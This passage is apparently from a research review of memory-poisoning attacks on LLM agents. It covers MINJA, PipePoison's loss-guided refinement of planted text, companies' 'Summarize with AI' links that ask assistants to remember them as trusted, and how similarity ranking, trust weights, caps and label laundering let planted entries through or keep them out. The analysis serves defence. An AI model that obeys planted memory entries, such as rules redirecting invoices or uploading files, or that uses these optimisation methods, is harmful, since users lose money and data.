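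At the higher *ShadowMerge* price, 360 texts would cost about 12 cents. The harder requirement is knowing the questions in advance, as this attacker did, so that the entries can be worded to match them. Karunanidhi considers this realistic for an assistant with a known purpose, but it is much easier to predict that people will ask a personal assistant about music than that one of them will ask how many playlists they have. An attacker who has to guess would need entries for many questions that nobody asks. The extra text would still be cheap, but each entry has to get through the same channel, and a web page full of made-up exchanges about playlists might look odd to a person.

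The attacker also needs an agent that saves what it reads. Karunanidhi assumes a channel such as web browsing, tool output or a memory shared with other agents. How often such content is saved to memory varies widely, so a sentence that costs a fraction of a cent may have to be placed many times.

### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

Some businesses plant entries by getting users to submit the request themselves. Many AI assistants accept links that open a new chat with a request already filled in. *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that companies put such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The request asks the assistant to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Since the request arrives as the user's own message, an assistant that trusts its user has little reason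 to refuse it.

Microsoft's Defender security team examined AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic. It found 50 distinct prompts of this kind (the post's summary says "over 50") from 31 companies in industries including finance, health and law. Some prompts tried to store whole passages of marketing copy. All the senders were real businesses, and one sold security products. The links pointed to assistants including Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity.

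Planting an entry takes very little effort. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, including a package called CiteMET with ready-to-use code for the buttons, and to website plugins that do the same. Their makers market them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". A company that installs one needs no model, no search and no knowledge of how the assistant ranks its memories.

Microsoft observed attempts, but its post doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the request or whether any later recommendation changed. In a demonstration with a fictional website, the assistant did save the site as a trusted source. The post's story of a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. Microsoft adds that how well these prompts worked varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce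 behaviour reported earlier in Copilot.

The count of 50 is also hard to use as a measure of how common the practice is. It covers distinct prompts rather than emails or clicks, and it leaves out website buttons whose links never appeared in the email Microsoft examined.

These links are easier to detect than a plain false sentence. The request is readable in the link's address and has to name the company it promotes, which suggests who planted it. Microsoft published searches that security teams can run for links to AI assistants containing words such as "remember", "trusted" and "authoritative". A company could avoid those words by stating a preference as an ordinary fact. If Microsoft's researchers searched for the same words in their own study, they would have missed companies that already do this.

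## How similarity ranking admits or drops planted entries

An attacker can plant an entry with almost no effort, but the entry has no effect until a later search returns it. The search ranks entries by how closely they match the request, not by whether they are true or who supplied them. Whether a planted entry is returned therefore depends on what else the store holds on the same subject.

### One planted entry and five places

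Suppose an assistant retrieves the five notes most similar to the user's request (k = 5), and the user asks it to send the March invoice to a client. The planted note about copying invoices to a billing address has a similarity of 0.71 to this request. The scores in this example are invented.

| State of the store | Genuine notes above 0.71 | Rank of the planted note | Returned? |
|---|---|---|---|
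| 20 genuine notes, the best at 0.78 and 0.74 | 2 | 3rd | Yes |
| 1,000 notes on travel and recipes added, none above 0.35 | 2 | 3rd | Yes |
| Two invoice notes added, at 0.83 and 0.76 | 4 | 5th | Yes |
| One more invoice note added, at 0.73 | 5 | 6th | No |

The thousand notes on travel and recipes cut the planted share of the store from about 5% to 0.1% but didn't lower the planted note's rank. Three invoice notes pushed it out of the retrieved results, but only for this request, since a differently worded one would give every note a new score.

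The example also suggests how much a store must grow before retrieval drops a planted entry. If no genuine entry initially outranks the planted one for a given request, and a fraction *p* of new genuine entries would outrank it, it takes about *k*/*p* new entries to push it out of the top *k*. With *k* = 5, that is 50 entries if one in ten would outrank it and 5,000 if one in a thousand would.

### MINJA among other users' records

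This fraction probably explains why harmless queries from other users more than halved MINJA's success on MIMIC-III but made much less difference on eICU and Webshop. Dong and colleagues point to the short, similarly worded questions in MIMIC-III.

Their sample questions fit this explanation. One MIMIC-III question is about a patient's first measured weight on the first hospital visit. The same question about another patient would differ only in the five-digit patient ID, so its embedding would be almost identical. On eICU, the victim term is a drug, and its name can be as long as "phenylephrine 40 mg in 250 ml ns", which makes up a large part of the question. A record about another drug is then a noticeably worse match.

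The lower write rate accounts for roughly a third of the drop in attack success on MIMIC-III, since success would have ended at about 57% if it had fallen only in proportion to the write rate. Ranking may also have caused some of that third, because progressive shortening relies on the search returning the previous round's entry.

None of the added queries mentioned the victim term, so the planted records were never ranked against genuine records about the same patient. Even the largest store, with only 100 harmless queries, was very small compared with what a hospital would hold.

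### The re-test with genuine records about the victim

In January 2026, Sunil and colleagues re-tested MINJA with some of those records in place. They asked one question, about the length of the victim's last stay in intensive care, and tried 50 wordings of the false redirection. The store started empty in one condition and held six genuine records in the others, only two of them about the victim. The attacker sent two versions of the attack question in the first two rows below and four in the last two.

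| Store at the start | k | GPT-4o-mini, write rate | GPT-4o-mini, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B, write rate | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 100% | 62% | 100% | 53% |
| Six genuine records | 3 | 27% | 7% | over 99% | 0% |
| Six genuine records | 5 | 50% | 20% | 94% | 13% |
| Six genuine records | 10 | 100% | 38% | 98% | 27% |

At k = 3, sending four versions instead of two made no significant difference. Sunil and colleagues conclude that genuine records about the victim crowd out the planted ones, and that a real hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack this way.

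The result is hard to generalise because this agent ranks its memories by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, instead of by embeddings. Edit distance penalises length heavily. The shorter of the two sample redirections in the paper is about 100 characters long and remains attached to the stored question, so that entry is about 100 edits away from the victim's plain question. The victim's question has only 69 characters, so any question of 100 characters or fewer, whatever its subject, is at most 100 edits away from it. The four records that had nothing to do with the victim may therefore have outranked the planted ones too. They would be less likely to do so in an embedding search.

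The test also seems to have left out MINJA's last step. In the paper's example, both versions of the attack question still contain the false redirection, whereas Dong and colleagues shortened theirs until only a harmless question was left. However, the victim asked the same question the attacker had used, which favours the attack.

The last row of the table helps separate the effect of ranking from the effect of having genuine records in the store. Six genuine records and four planted ones make ten, so if the researchers reset the store for each wording, a search with k = 10 returned every record and ranking filtered out nothing. The attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini was still only 38%, compared with 62% when the store started empty. The genuine records seem to have made the model less likely to act on the planted ones even when it saw both. If so, the further fall to 7% at k = 3 is mostly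 due to ranking. This division is rough because the number of attack versions also changed and the samples were small. The second row's exact rates, 6.67% and 26.67%, are possible with 15, 30 or 45 trials but not with 50.

A patient admitted yesterday has hardly any records of their own, even if the memory holds millions, so their protection from planted entries depends on how similar questions about other patients are to questions about them.

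### PipePoison: practising against a full store

In these MINJA tests, the attacker wrote the text without checking how it would rank against genuine records. In PipePoison, an attack that Zang and colleagues presented in September 2026, the attacker tests each draft against a store full of competing entries before publishing it. The attacker uses the indirect route and knows only the general subject of later questions, not their wording. In one example, the attacker tries to make the agent remember a budget of $2,200 for a celebration.

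The attacker sets up a practice agent with 1,000 harmless memories on the same subject in its store, all generated by a language model. Each draft goes through the whole cycle and receives three scores.

- The writing score *w* applies to the best memory that the writer produces from the draft. It is the square root of the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how close the memory is in meaning to the aim and the other for how many of the important terms survive.
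- The retrieval score *r* is 1 if the search returns that memory among its top k results and 0 if it does not.
- The use score *u* compares the agent's behaviour with and without the memory. If *a* and *b* measure how well the behaviour matches the aim in each case, then *u* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). A memory that changes nothing scores 0.5.

PipePoison's retrieval score is based on whether a search actually returns the planted entry. When Pulipaka and colleagues reworded false memories for their sleeper attack, they instead maximised a memory's average similarity to a list of likely questions. A memory with a higher average can be retrieved less often. Suppose that the fifth-highest score among the genuine notes is 0.75 for each of two questions. A wording that scores 0.72 for both has a higher average than one that scores 0.90 and 0.50, but a search with k = 5 never returns the first wording and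 returns the second for one of the two questions.

The attacker then needs to know which part of the draft to fix. Zang and colleagues calculate a loss for each stage:

$$\ell_w = 1-w,\qquad \ell_r = w\,(1-r),\qquad \ell_u = w\,r\,(1-u)$$

A language model revises the draft for the stage with the largest loss. If *w* = 0.3, *r* = 0 and *u* = 0.6, the losses are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, so the model works on writing first, even though retrieval has the lowest score. Adding search terms would help little while the memory writer is discarding most of the text. Once *w* reaches 0.9, the losses become 0.1, 0.9 and 0, and the model moves on to retrieval. It keeps a separate instruction for each stage and changes only one at a time, so that fixing retrieval doesn't undo the progress on writing.

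The process stops after 50 rounds, or earlier if the overall score

$$F=\big(w\,r\,u\,\min\{w,r,u\}\big)^{1/4}$$

reaches a threshold, normally 0.7. The minimum makes the weakest stage count twice. In a test with identical practice and victim systems, the attack succeeded 43% of the time when the attacker learned only whether each draft had worked. Giving the attacker separate scores for the three stages raised this to 52%, and the linked losses raised it to 73%.

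Lowering the threshold to 0.5 cut success to between 32% and 39%. Under the formula, a draft that gets retrieved but changes nothing has *u* = 0.5 and passes with a writing score of only 0.36, which may explain the drop. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased success to 91% on the system the attacker had practised on but reduced it to between 46% and 58% on other systems, because the text had become too specialised.

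An attacker who doesn't know which system will read the planted text can refine it on several systems at once. PipePoison gives more weight to the systems and stages where the text does worst, so that good results on easy systems don't offset failures on hard ones. This weighting raised the success rate on systems not used for refinement from 41–45% to 67–69%.

The main test used GPT-5.4, 300 tasks and 12 combinations of agent framework and memory system. Each victim's store held 1,000 genuine memories, including the ones with the correct answers. When the attacker had practised on the same combination, PipePoison succeeded in 73.4% of cases, compared with 54.3% for the next best attack. Without an attack, the agents did what the attacker wanted 0.35% of the time. PipePoison's text took an average of 4.6 rounds to prepare, or 27.8 when both the framework and the model were unfamiliar to the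 attacker.

### Store size, k and other tool results

Zang and colleagues then tested the attack on four victim set-ups, one familiar to the attacker and three unfamiliar. When the store grew from 100 to 3,000 genuine memories, the write rate stayed about the same, because extra memories don't change how the writer handles a new text. The search, however, returned the planted entry less often. Its retrieval rate fell most, from 99% to 77%, in a set-up whose combination of language model and embedding model was new to the attacker. Even with 3,000 memories, the whole attack succeeded 59% to 69% of the time.

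In that worst case, retrieval fell 13 points to 86% as the number of memories grew tenfold to 1,000. It fell another nine points when that number tripled, so the decline shows no sign of levelling off. At the same pace, retrieval would be a little under 60% at 30,000 memories, but three measurements are a weak basis for a forecast.

Another of their tests shows that the subject of the new memories matters. They used a search that ranks older entries lower and let 100 further sessions pass. The attack succeeded 57% to 66% of the time when the new memories were unrelated to the planted one and 49% to 59% when they were related. Unrelated memories could lower the planted entry's rank only by making it older.

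The researchers also varied k from 1 to 9 with 1,000 memories in the store. Success was 34% to 39% at k = 1 and 67% to 73% at k = 5, with little gain after that. Since a search with k = 1 returns only the top entry, the planted one must have ranked first in at least a third of tasks, ahead of the memory that held the right answer. Success did not fall at larger k, whereas it did for the weaker attacks in the MemPoison tests.

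Another experiment changed how much other text arrived with the attack. A tool such as a web search usually returns several items, and the memory writer has to choose among them. Going from one returned item to ten had these effects:

| Measure | One item | Ten items |
|---|---|---|
| Write rate | 75–83% | 52–61% |
| Retrieval (failed writes included) | 91–98% | 78–88% |
| Whole attack | 71–76% | 47–52% |

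Most of the loss occurred before any search. The whole-attack rate was about nine tenths of the write rate in both columns, so the planted entries that were written to memory were almost as effective as before. An attacker might avoid this loss by supplying all the items, for instance by filling a product page with reviews.

### Requests unrelated to the planted entry

Retrieval can also return a planted entry when the user asks about something else. Pulipaka and colleagues compared two ways of choosing memories for such requests. The first was top-k retrieval with the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B and no minimum score. The second used the language model GPT-OSS-20B to read the request and every stored memory, then pick only the useful ones. The ranges below cover entries worded by six assistants.

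| Planted entry meant to change | Request | Top 15 | Top 5 | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Related | 97–99% | 90–92% | 90–95% |
| Answers | Unrelated | 34–44% | 3–6% | 3–8% |
| Actions | Related | 100% | 100% | 94–98% |
| Actions | Unrelated | 99% | 98–99% | 13–19% |

The 19% belongs to GPT-5.5, for which the paper also gives 13% elsewhere.

Much as one would expect, entries meant to change answers appeared in the top 15 memories for unrelated conversations only slightly more often than they would in a random draw, and in the top five less often. A random draw of 15 from the store of 40 to 60 memories would include a given entry 25% to 38% of the time, and a draw of five would include it 8% to 13% of the time.

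More surprisingly, the last row shows that a planted work rule, such as one to upload every exported file to a certain address, came back among the top five for almost every task, including unrelated ones. The lack of a minimum score can't fully explain this, because a random draw would return the rule only about a tenth of the time. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute the result to the similarity in meaning between planted work rules and requests to an agent. The other contents of the store probably contributed too. The researchers had filled it with harmless memories about users, and a request to finish a report resembles a rule about finished reports more than a note about someone's diet. The planted rule would have faced more competition if the store had also held many genuine work rules.

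A retrieved rule still has to change what the agent does. For unrelated tasks, Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that the whole attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro would succeed 27.5% of the time with top-k retrieval, compared with 5% when the selector chose the memories. The 27.5% figure is probably much too high, because they took the action rate from the selector test instead of running the agents on the top-k results. In that test, Gemini followed the rule in 5 of the 12 cases (41.7%) where the selector had judged it useful. When the researchers put every memory in context, Gemini followed the rule in 10.6% of unrelated tasks, and using that rate lowers the top-k estimate to about 7%.

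The selector is the better filter for unrelated requests, but for related ones it still returned at least 90% of planted entries. Dong and colleagues argue, without testing it, that a language model choosing past examples would still pick MINJA's planted record because it looks like the most relevant one. Having the selector read every memory for every request would also be slow and expensive in a large store. A practical system might use embeddings to make a shortlist and a selector to choose from it. The selector would still have to read the planted text, and an attacker could try to word that text so that it seems useful for any task.

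### Minimum scores and smaller k

Top-k retrieval always returns k entries, however low their similarity. If the store had only four notes about food and k were greater than four, a request for a soup recipe could bring back the planted invoice note, with a similarity of perhaps 0.22.

A minimum score of 0.5, for example, would leave the place empty, but it would not filter out the same note for the request to send an invoice, where the note scores 0.71. A minimum therefore removes planted entries mainly from the requests where they do the least harm, since the models in the sleeper study followed unrelated entries far less often than related ones.

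The operator would also have to choose the minimum score. Too high a minimum drops genuine notes that use different words from the request, and a value that suits one embedding model may not suit another, since scores are distributed differently across models. None of these four research groups tested a minimum score. Whether one would keep work rules out of unrelated tasks depends on how high those rules score, which can't be determined from their rank alone.

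Reducing k has a similar weakness. In the sleeper study, going from 15 to 5 nearly eliminated answer-changing entries in unrelated conversations, but lowered their rate in related ones by only about seven points and made no difference to work rules. Reducing k also removes genuine entries. Dong and colleagues tested their exam agent at different values of k after a MINJA attack, using questions without the victim term. Accuracy fell by 11.1 points at k = 2, 10.0 at k = 5 and 4.4 at k = 8. They think the larger k helped because it brought in more harmless examples.

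A small k therefore keeps more planted entries out but leaves fewer genuine ones to counter any that get in.

### Combining keyword and embedding search

Many systems search by keyword as well as by embedding, because embeddings can blur exact details such as names and numbers. How they merge the results affects the attacker's chances. MemoryGraft's target took the top three records from each search. Under this rule, a planted entry is retrieved if it ranks in the top three of either search. If an entry had a 30% chance in each search and the two were independent, its chance of being retrieved would be 51%. The real gain would usually be smaller, because text that shares many words with a request tends to be close to it in meaning too.

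Other systems combine the keyword and meaning scores and rank once. An entry stuffed with keywords might score 0.9 for keywords and 0.3 for meaning, an average of 0.6. A genuine note scoring 0.65 on both would outrank it, even though the planted entry would have come first in a separate keyword search. An attacker can respond by writing entries to match on both keywords and meaning, as InjecMEM's anchor does for MemoryOS.

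Keyword search might also remove some of the accidental protection that MINJA's victims had on MIMIC-III. Formulas such as BM25 give rare words extra weight, and a patient's ID number is very rare. Records about other patients would therefore rank lower, while the planted records and any genuine ones about the victim would rank higher. This might make a patient with a long history safer than before but a new patient less safe. None of the four studies tested a combined search, so this is a prediction.

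### Changing the embedding model or adding noise

The evidence suggests that an attack prepared for one embedding model will also work on another. Dong and colleagues ran MINJA on the hospital agent with six embedding models and found that its performance was stable. PipePoison's retrieval rate ranged from 91% to 99% across three embedding models, and the whole attack succeeded 70% to 73% of the time, but the attacker had practised on the model used in each test. When the language model and the embedding model were both new to the attacker, the search still returned the planted entry 89% to 91% of the time.

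This makes sense for attacks that rely on ordinary wording, because any good embedding model places a question close to a text that asks or answers nearly the same thing. A planted entry that resembles the user's question will therefore rank highly with most models. Neither attack uses a trigger tuned to one model's embeddings, as AgentPoison does, so these results don't show how well such a trigger would work with a different model.

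Dong and colleagues also added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to each number in the embeddings during retrieval. On the shopping agent with GPT-4o, the write rate stayed at 100% and attack success fell from 97.8% to 95.6%, a difference of two questions in 90. They describe the noise as moderate and conclude that the attack is robust.

The noise had less effect on the ranking than that description suggests. If **q** is the query's embedding, scaled to length 1, and ε_i is the noise added to the *i*-th number of an entry's embedding, the entry's score changes by roughly

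$$\sum_i q_i\,\varepsilon_i,\qquad\text{with standard deviation}\quad 0.01\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i q_i^2}=0.01$$

Changes of this size matter only when two scores are almost equal. In the invoice example, the planted note at 0.71 would overtake the genuine one at 0.73 about 8% of the time. The test also used Webshop, where adding 75 harmless queries had barely affected the attack, so few genuine records scored close enough to a planted one to swap places with it. Noise might change the results more on MIMIC-III, where planted and genuine records have much closer scores. But it could move planted entries up as easily as down, and it would also scramble the order of the genuine records.

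## Ranking by trust, age and past usefulness

A search that ranks only by similarity treats a line from a stranger's email like one the user typed. Some memory systems therefore add other signals to the score, such as trust in the source, how recent an entry is, how important it seems and how often it has helped with earlier tasks. The usual method is a weighted sum:

$$S(m)=w_s\,\text{sim}(q,m)+w_t\,\text{trust}(m)+w_r\,\text{recency}(m)+w_i\,\text{importance}(m)+w_u\,\text{usefulness}(m)$$

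Here *q* is the request, *m* is an entry, and the developer chooses the weights *w*.

An attacker can influence most of these signals. A newly planted entry is recent by default. If a language model rates importance, the attacker can word the entry to sound important. An entry also looks useful if the agent retrieves it during tasks that go well. Trust is harder to fake when it depends on the channel an entry came through rather than its wording.

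### Weighted sums and hard gates

Suppose the planted note about copying invoices has a similarity of 0.71 to the user's request, and a genuine invoice note has 0.65. The system weights similarity by 0.6 and trust by 0.15, and it sets trust to 0.7 for text the user types and 0 for text that arrives by email. The genuine note, which the user typed, scores 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.495, and the planted note, which arrived by email, scores 0.6 × 0.71 = 0.426. If the attacker rewords the planted note until its similarity reaches 0.90, it scores 0.54 and ranks first.

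A hard gate removes every entry below some limit before ranking starts. A trust limit of 0.5 removes the planted note however similar it is to the request, but it also removes an airline's email about a changed departure time. A weighted sum can have the same effect as a gate if the trust weight is so large that no similarity can make up for low trust.

### When trust outweighs similarity

In August 2026, Karunanidhi described an attack that planted plain false sentences in Aegis, an open-source memory system made by Karunanidhi's own company. Aegis's screening refused none of the 360 planted entries, so ranking was the only defence left. The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories. Each question had its own store of about 250 exchanges, three of them planted, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered from the 15 highest-scoring entries. Without a trust term in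 the score, all three planted entries, 1.2% of the store, reached the context for every question and made up 20% of the entries the model read.

Aegis gives entries from untrusted channels, such as web pages and tool output, a trust value of 0. Entries from the user's own conversation, which it calls internal, get 0.7. If a genuine and a planted entry are equal on every other signal, the genuine one ranks higher when

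$$w_s s_g+w_t\tau_g>w_s s_p+w_t\tau_p$$

where *s* is similarity, τ is trust, and the subscripts stand for genuine and planted. Rearranging gives the largest similarity advantage that trust can overcome:

$$s_p-s_g<\frac{w_t(\tau_g-\tau_p)}{w_s}$$

Aegis came with a trust weight of 0.15 and a similarity weight of 0.60, so trust could offset a similarity advantage of at most 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The planted entries reused the wording of the questions, which made them 0.32 more similar to the questions than the genuine evidence was. They therefore ranked above the genuine evidence despite their lower trust. Karunanidhi then tried a trust weight of 0.35 and a similarity weight of 0.45, which raise the limit to 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 = 0.544, well above 0.32.

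| Store and trust weight | Accuracy | Planted share of the context | Planted entry ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no trust term | 30.0% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, 0.15 (as released) | 31.7% | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, 0.35 | 47.5% | 8.8% | 2% |

The released setting made no significant difference to accuracy. It moved the planted entries out of first place for 13% of the questions, probably because their similarity advantage varied around its average of 0.32. But the context had room for 15 entries, so the planted ones stayed in it after dropping a few ranks.

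The higher weight recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy. Planted entries almost never ranked first, but an average of 1.3 of the three still reached the model, filling 8.8% of the 15 places. An attacker who tested the entries against the search would probably do better.

### When the truth comes from an untrusted source

In that test, every untrusted entry was false and every trusted one was genuine, so the trust label alone was enough to identify the false entries. Karunanidhi built two more sets of stores to separate an entry's trust label from whether the entry was true.

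The first had the same questions and planted entries, but 18.7% of its content was harmless material labelled untrusted, so about 94% of the untrusted entries were harmless. Accuracy was 31.7% with no trust term and 70.0% with the higher trust weight. This result makes the defence look better than it is, because none of the harmless untrusted entries contained an answer. Filtering them out could only help, by removing distractions.

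Distractions may not explain much of the improvement, though. At the same trust weight, accuracy was 22.5 points higher than in the original test, but the harmless untrusted entries had filled only 6.6% of the context. Karunanidhi doesn't report how much of the context the planted entries filled for this set, so it is unclear whether the weight kept more of them out.

The second set contained no attack, and the exchanges labelled untrusted were the ones containing the answers. Without the trust term, these exchanges filled about half the context, and accuracy was 85.8%. With the higher weight, the search returned none of them for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4.2%, though the model replied that it didn't know in 96.2% of its answers.

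Few real stores would have all their evidence labelled untrusted. Karunanidhi estimates that the loss is proportional: if a tenth of the evidence came through untrusted channels, the agent would fail to answer about a tenth of the questions it otherwise could. An email assistant could lose far more, because most of what it needs to remember comes from other people. An attacker could also use the weighting to hide a true fact by getting it into the store through an untrusted channel, provided the agent had no trusted copy.

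### Whether any weight could work

Karunanidhi concludes that this kind of trust term has no usable setting, because a weight strong enough to resist an attacker also shuts out everything untrusted. But the tests covered only two settings, one too weak and one too strong. The limit equals the measured advantage of 0.32 when the trust weight is about 0.46 times the similarity weight (0.32/0.7). This break-even ratio lies between the two tested ratios, which were 0.25 in the released setting and 0.78 in the stronger one. With a similarity weight of 0.5, the break-even trust weight would be about 0.23.

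The paper's argument for total exclusion is also too strong. It claims that once a trusted entry has a similarity above about 0.5, an untrusted entry would need a similarity above 1, the maximum, to rank at all. But the untrusted entry would need that only to outrank that particular trusted one. The store must hold 15 trusted entries that outrank it to keep it out of a list of 15. Planted entries still made up 8.8% of the context, which shows that many questions had fewer than 15 such trusted entries.

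No trust weight can admit true evidence from an untrusted channel and exclude a more similar planted entry from the same channel. Both entries get the same trust value, so the more similar one ranks higher at any weight. The margin formula gives the same result. Let *d* be how much more similar the true evidence is to the question than the trusted entry that would take the 15th place, and let *L* be the largest similarity advantage that trust can overcome. The search returns the untrusted evidence only when *L* is less than *d*. The planted entry is 0.32 more similar than the evidence, so excluding it requires *L* to be greater than *d* + 0.32, and no value of *L* meets both conditions.

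An operator might settle for letting planted entries into the context as long as they rank below any trusted evidence, while still wanting the search to find untrusted evidence when there is no trusted evidence. This requires *L* to be between 0.32 and *d*, which is possible only for questions where *d* is above 0.32. The tests suggest that *d* was below 0.544 for every question, since the stronger setting always excluded the untrusted evidence, but they don't show how often *d* was above 0.32. A weight in the untested gap might therefore work for some questions, but the benefit could be small because a single planted text can mislead a model without ranking first.

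### Limiting the places for untrusted entries

As an alternative, Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many places in the context untrusted entries can occupy, but has not built or tested this. The search would rank trusted and untrusted entries together by similarity to the query, then skip untrusted ones beyond the limit. An attacker couldn't exceed the limit by making entries more similar to the query, and the highest-ranked untrusted entries could still get in.

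The right limit on untrusted entries would depend on the task. With 15 places and three planted entries, a limit of three changes nothing. A limit of one would cut the planted share of the context to 6.7%, but it would also allow only one piece of untrusted evidence. That would often not be enough, because some LongMemEval questions require the model to combine facts from several conversations.

A cap could also make an attack worse. If the cap is three, and both the true entries and the three planted ones come from untrusted channels, the planted entries take all three places because they are more similar to the question. Without a cap, the model would also have seen some of the true entries. A separate cap for each website or sender would avoid this if the attacker controlled only one, but an attacker can often create more.

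### How a summary hides an entry's origin

Trust weights, gates and caps all rely on correct labels. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that an attacker can get untrusted content relabelled as trusted without breaking into anything, and calls this laundering. It can happen in three ways:

- The agent summarises a web page in its own words and saves the summary, which then looks like the agent's own note.
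- A trusted tool returns text that the attacker supplied, as when a calendar shows the description from a stranger's invitation.
- The attacker plants the same claim in several places, so that it seems to have independent support.

The invoice note is an example of the first kind, because the memory writer did not record that it came from a stranger's email. If a system trusts the agent's own notes as much as the user's words, laundering gives the planted entry the same trust score as an entry from the user. The planted entry then ranks on similarity alone, however large the trust weight.

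Louck tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on tasks where a planted entry was designed to cause a harmful action such as a payment. The defences were Louck's own simplified versions of published approaches. The trust score allowed an action if any entry supporting it looked harmless or if at least two entries agreed. The lineage rule blocked an action if a supporting entry could be traced to an untrusted source.

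| Defence | Harmful actions, direct attack | Harmful actions, laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Trust score | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% |
| Label fixed by origin | 0% | 0% |

The trust score stopped every direct attack but none of the laundered ones. To check whether the cutoff caused this, Louck had a language model rate each entry for malice from 0 to 100 and tried different cutoffs. The strictest cutoff blocked every attack, but also every legitimate action. The strictest cutoff that allowed every legitimate action let through 25.9% of the laundered attacks.

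The lineage rule did better because attackers couldn't get past it by repeating a claim. However, it allowed actions when an entry's origin was unclear. In a test with three models, 78% of attacks laundered through a summary succeeded. Refusing actions of unclear origin reduced this to 0%, but also blocked every legitimate action of that kind. Attacks laundered through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time, because the record correctly showed that the tool had supplied the text.

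Louck's solution sets the trust label when content arrives and passes it on to everything derived from that content. A summary of an untrusted page stays untrusted, as does the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input. The agent can use an untrusted value, such as a payment address, in a consequential action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that specific action. This strict rule applies to actions but not to retrieval, so the agent can still use an untrusted email from an airline to answer a question.

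A machine-checked proof shows that the rule holds in a small model of the system with three memory entries and at most two sessions. A further argument, checked partly by machine and partly by hand, extends the result to larger systems. The rule also worked with Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, because the labels were stored separately. On six models, harmful actions fell from 50.0% of trials to none, and the agents still carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions.

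The rule guarantees the 0% results when the labels are right, so they give little evidence of how often a real system would get the labels wrong. The rule also assumes that the system can verify the channel behind every entry. An attacker who takes over one trusted source still can't trigger the action, because the rule requires a second. But when Louck simulated the takeover of two independent sources, 67% of the attacks succeeded.

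The rule also does not block false answers, so Louck's gate would not have stopped the wrong answers in Karunanidhi's test. Adding inherited labels to a ranking like Aegis's might even do harm, since more of the agent's own notes would count as untrusted and a high trust weight would keep them from being retrieved.

### Trust that fades with age

An operator without reliable labels could have a model judge each entry instead. In the second half of their study, Sunil and colleagues gave every new entry a trust score between 0 and 1. The score depended on whether the agent's code was safe and relevant, whether its answer was correct and whether the text contained known attack phrases, such as a request to use one patient's records in place of another's. Entries with low scores were not stored. The scores of stored entries fell over time. The search excluded any entry whose score had dropped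 below a limit and ranked the rest by both similarity and trust.

The test used 101 attack queries and ran once with each of two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 entries that reached the scoring step, so the memory stayed safe but empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 entries and gave every one the maximum trust score of 1.0, although 54 of the 82 were malicious. A search with a minimum trust score of 0.5 would not have excluded any of them. Trust couldn't affect the ranking either, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged.

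The scoring also compared the agent's answers with the correct ones in the dataset, which a hospital would not have for a new question. Even with this check, the attacks received the maximum score, which suggests that the model's confidence was a poor measure of safety, as Sunil and colleagues acknowledge.

They expected fading trust to clear out planted entries over time, but their experiments didn't test this. In one run there was nothing in the store to fade, and in the other they don't report any entry falling below the limit. Fading also has a drawback, because it affects true and false entries equally. If trust halves every 30 days, a patient's allergy and a planted redirection that both start at 1.0 will reach the limit of 0.5 after 30 days. The attacker can then plant the redirection again, but the patient may never mention the allergy again.

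Ranking by age alone seems to offer limited protection, since PipePoison still succeeded at least about half the time when the search ranked older entries lower.

### Ranking by past success

*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system that judges entries by the task they came from. After each task, a language model verifier rates the agent's work on whether it finished the task, whether the evidence supports it, whether the steps were valid and whether the lesson applies elsewhere. The system stores the resulting score, label and confidence with the entry and uses them whenever it searches, merges or archives memories.

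MemGuard's search uses both methods. A hard filter first removes irrelevant, archived and low-confidence entries. A weighted sum then ranks the rest, adding points for relevance, the verifier's rating, recency and successful reuse, and subtracting them for being outdated or conflicting with other entries. Notes about past failures go through a separate search and appear as warnings, so they don't compete with ordinary entries for places. This separation loosely resembles Karunanidhi's cap, but it sorts entries by type instead of by trust.

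The ratings made the agents better at ordinary work. Across four models and four benchmarks of terminal, software and web tasks, MemGuard beat the strongest earlier system by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points. When Wang and colleagues retrieved memories by similarity alone in tests with Qwen-3.5-Plus, the success rate fell by 4.0 to 8.3 points, so much of the gain seems to come from how MemGuard chooses memories.

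The verifier made mistakes even though these tests had no attacker. Its labels matched the researchers' judgement in 83% to 86% of the cases they inspected, and in a larger check it marked 9.3% of failed tasks as successes. Later checks stopped 38 of 60 wrongly accepted entries before the agent could use them. The researchers say they can't guarantee the same protection against someone trying to fool the verifier.

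A bigger problem is that a harmful entry can come from a task that went well. If a verifier accepts the attacker's copy of an invoice, it will rate the session highly, and each later invoice will make the planted note look more useful.

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, use past success explicitly against planted entries, in groups of agents that share memories. Their search adds 0.8 times an entry's usefulness and 0.5 times its trust to its similarity, then subtracts penalties for risk. After each task, the usefulness *u* of every entry the agents used changes to

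$$u_{\text{new}}=0.8\,u+0.2\,R$$

where *R* is 1 if the task succeeded and −1 if it failed. Hard gates also block entries with a high risk score when agents write, retrieve, share or reuse them.

Under this formula, if a planted entry's usefulness starts at zero, five tasks in a row that look successful would raise it to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67, adding 0.54 to the entry's score. That is more than the 0.32 that planted entries in Karunanidhi's test gained by copying the wording of the questions. The attacker wouldn't have to reword anything, because the agent's ordinary work would improve the entry's rank.

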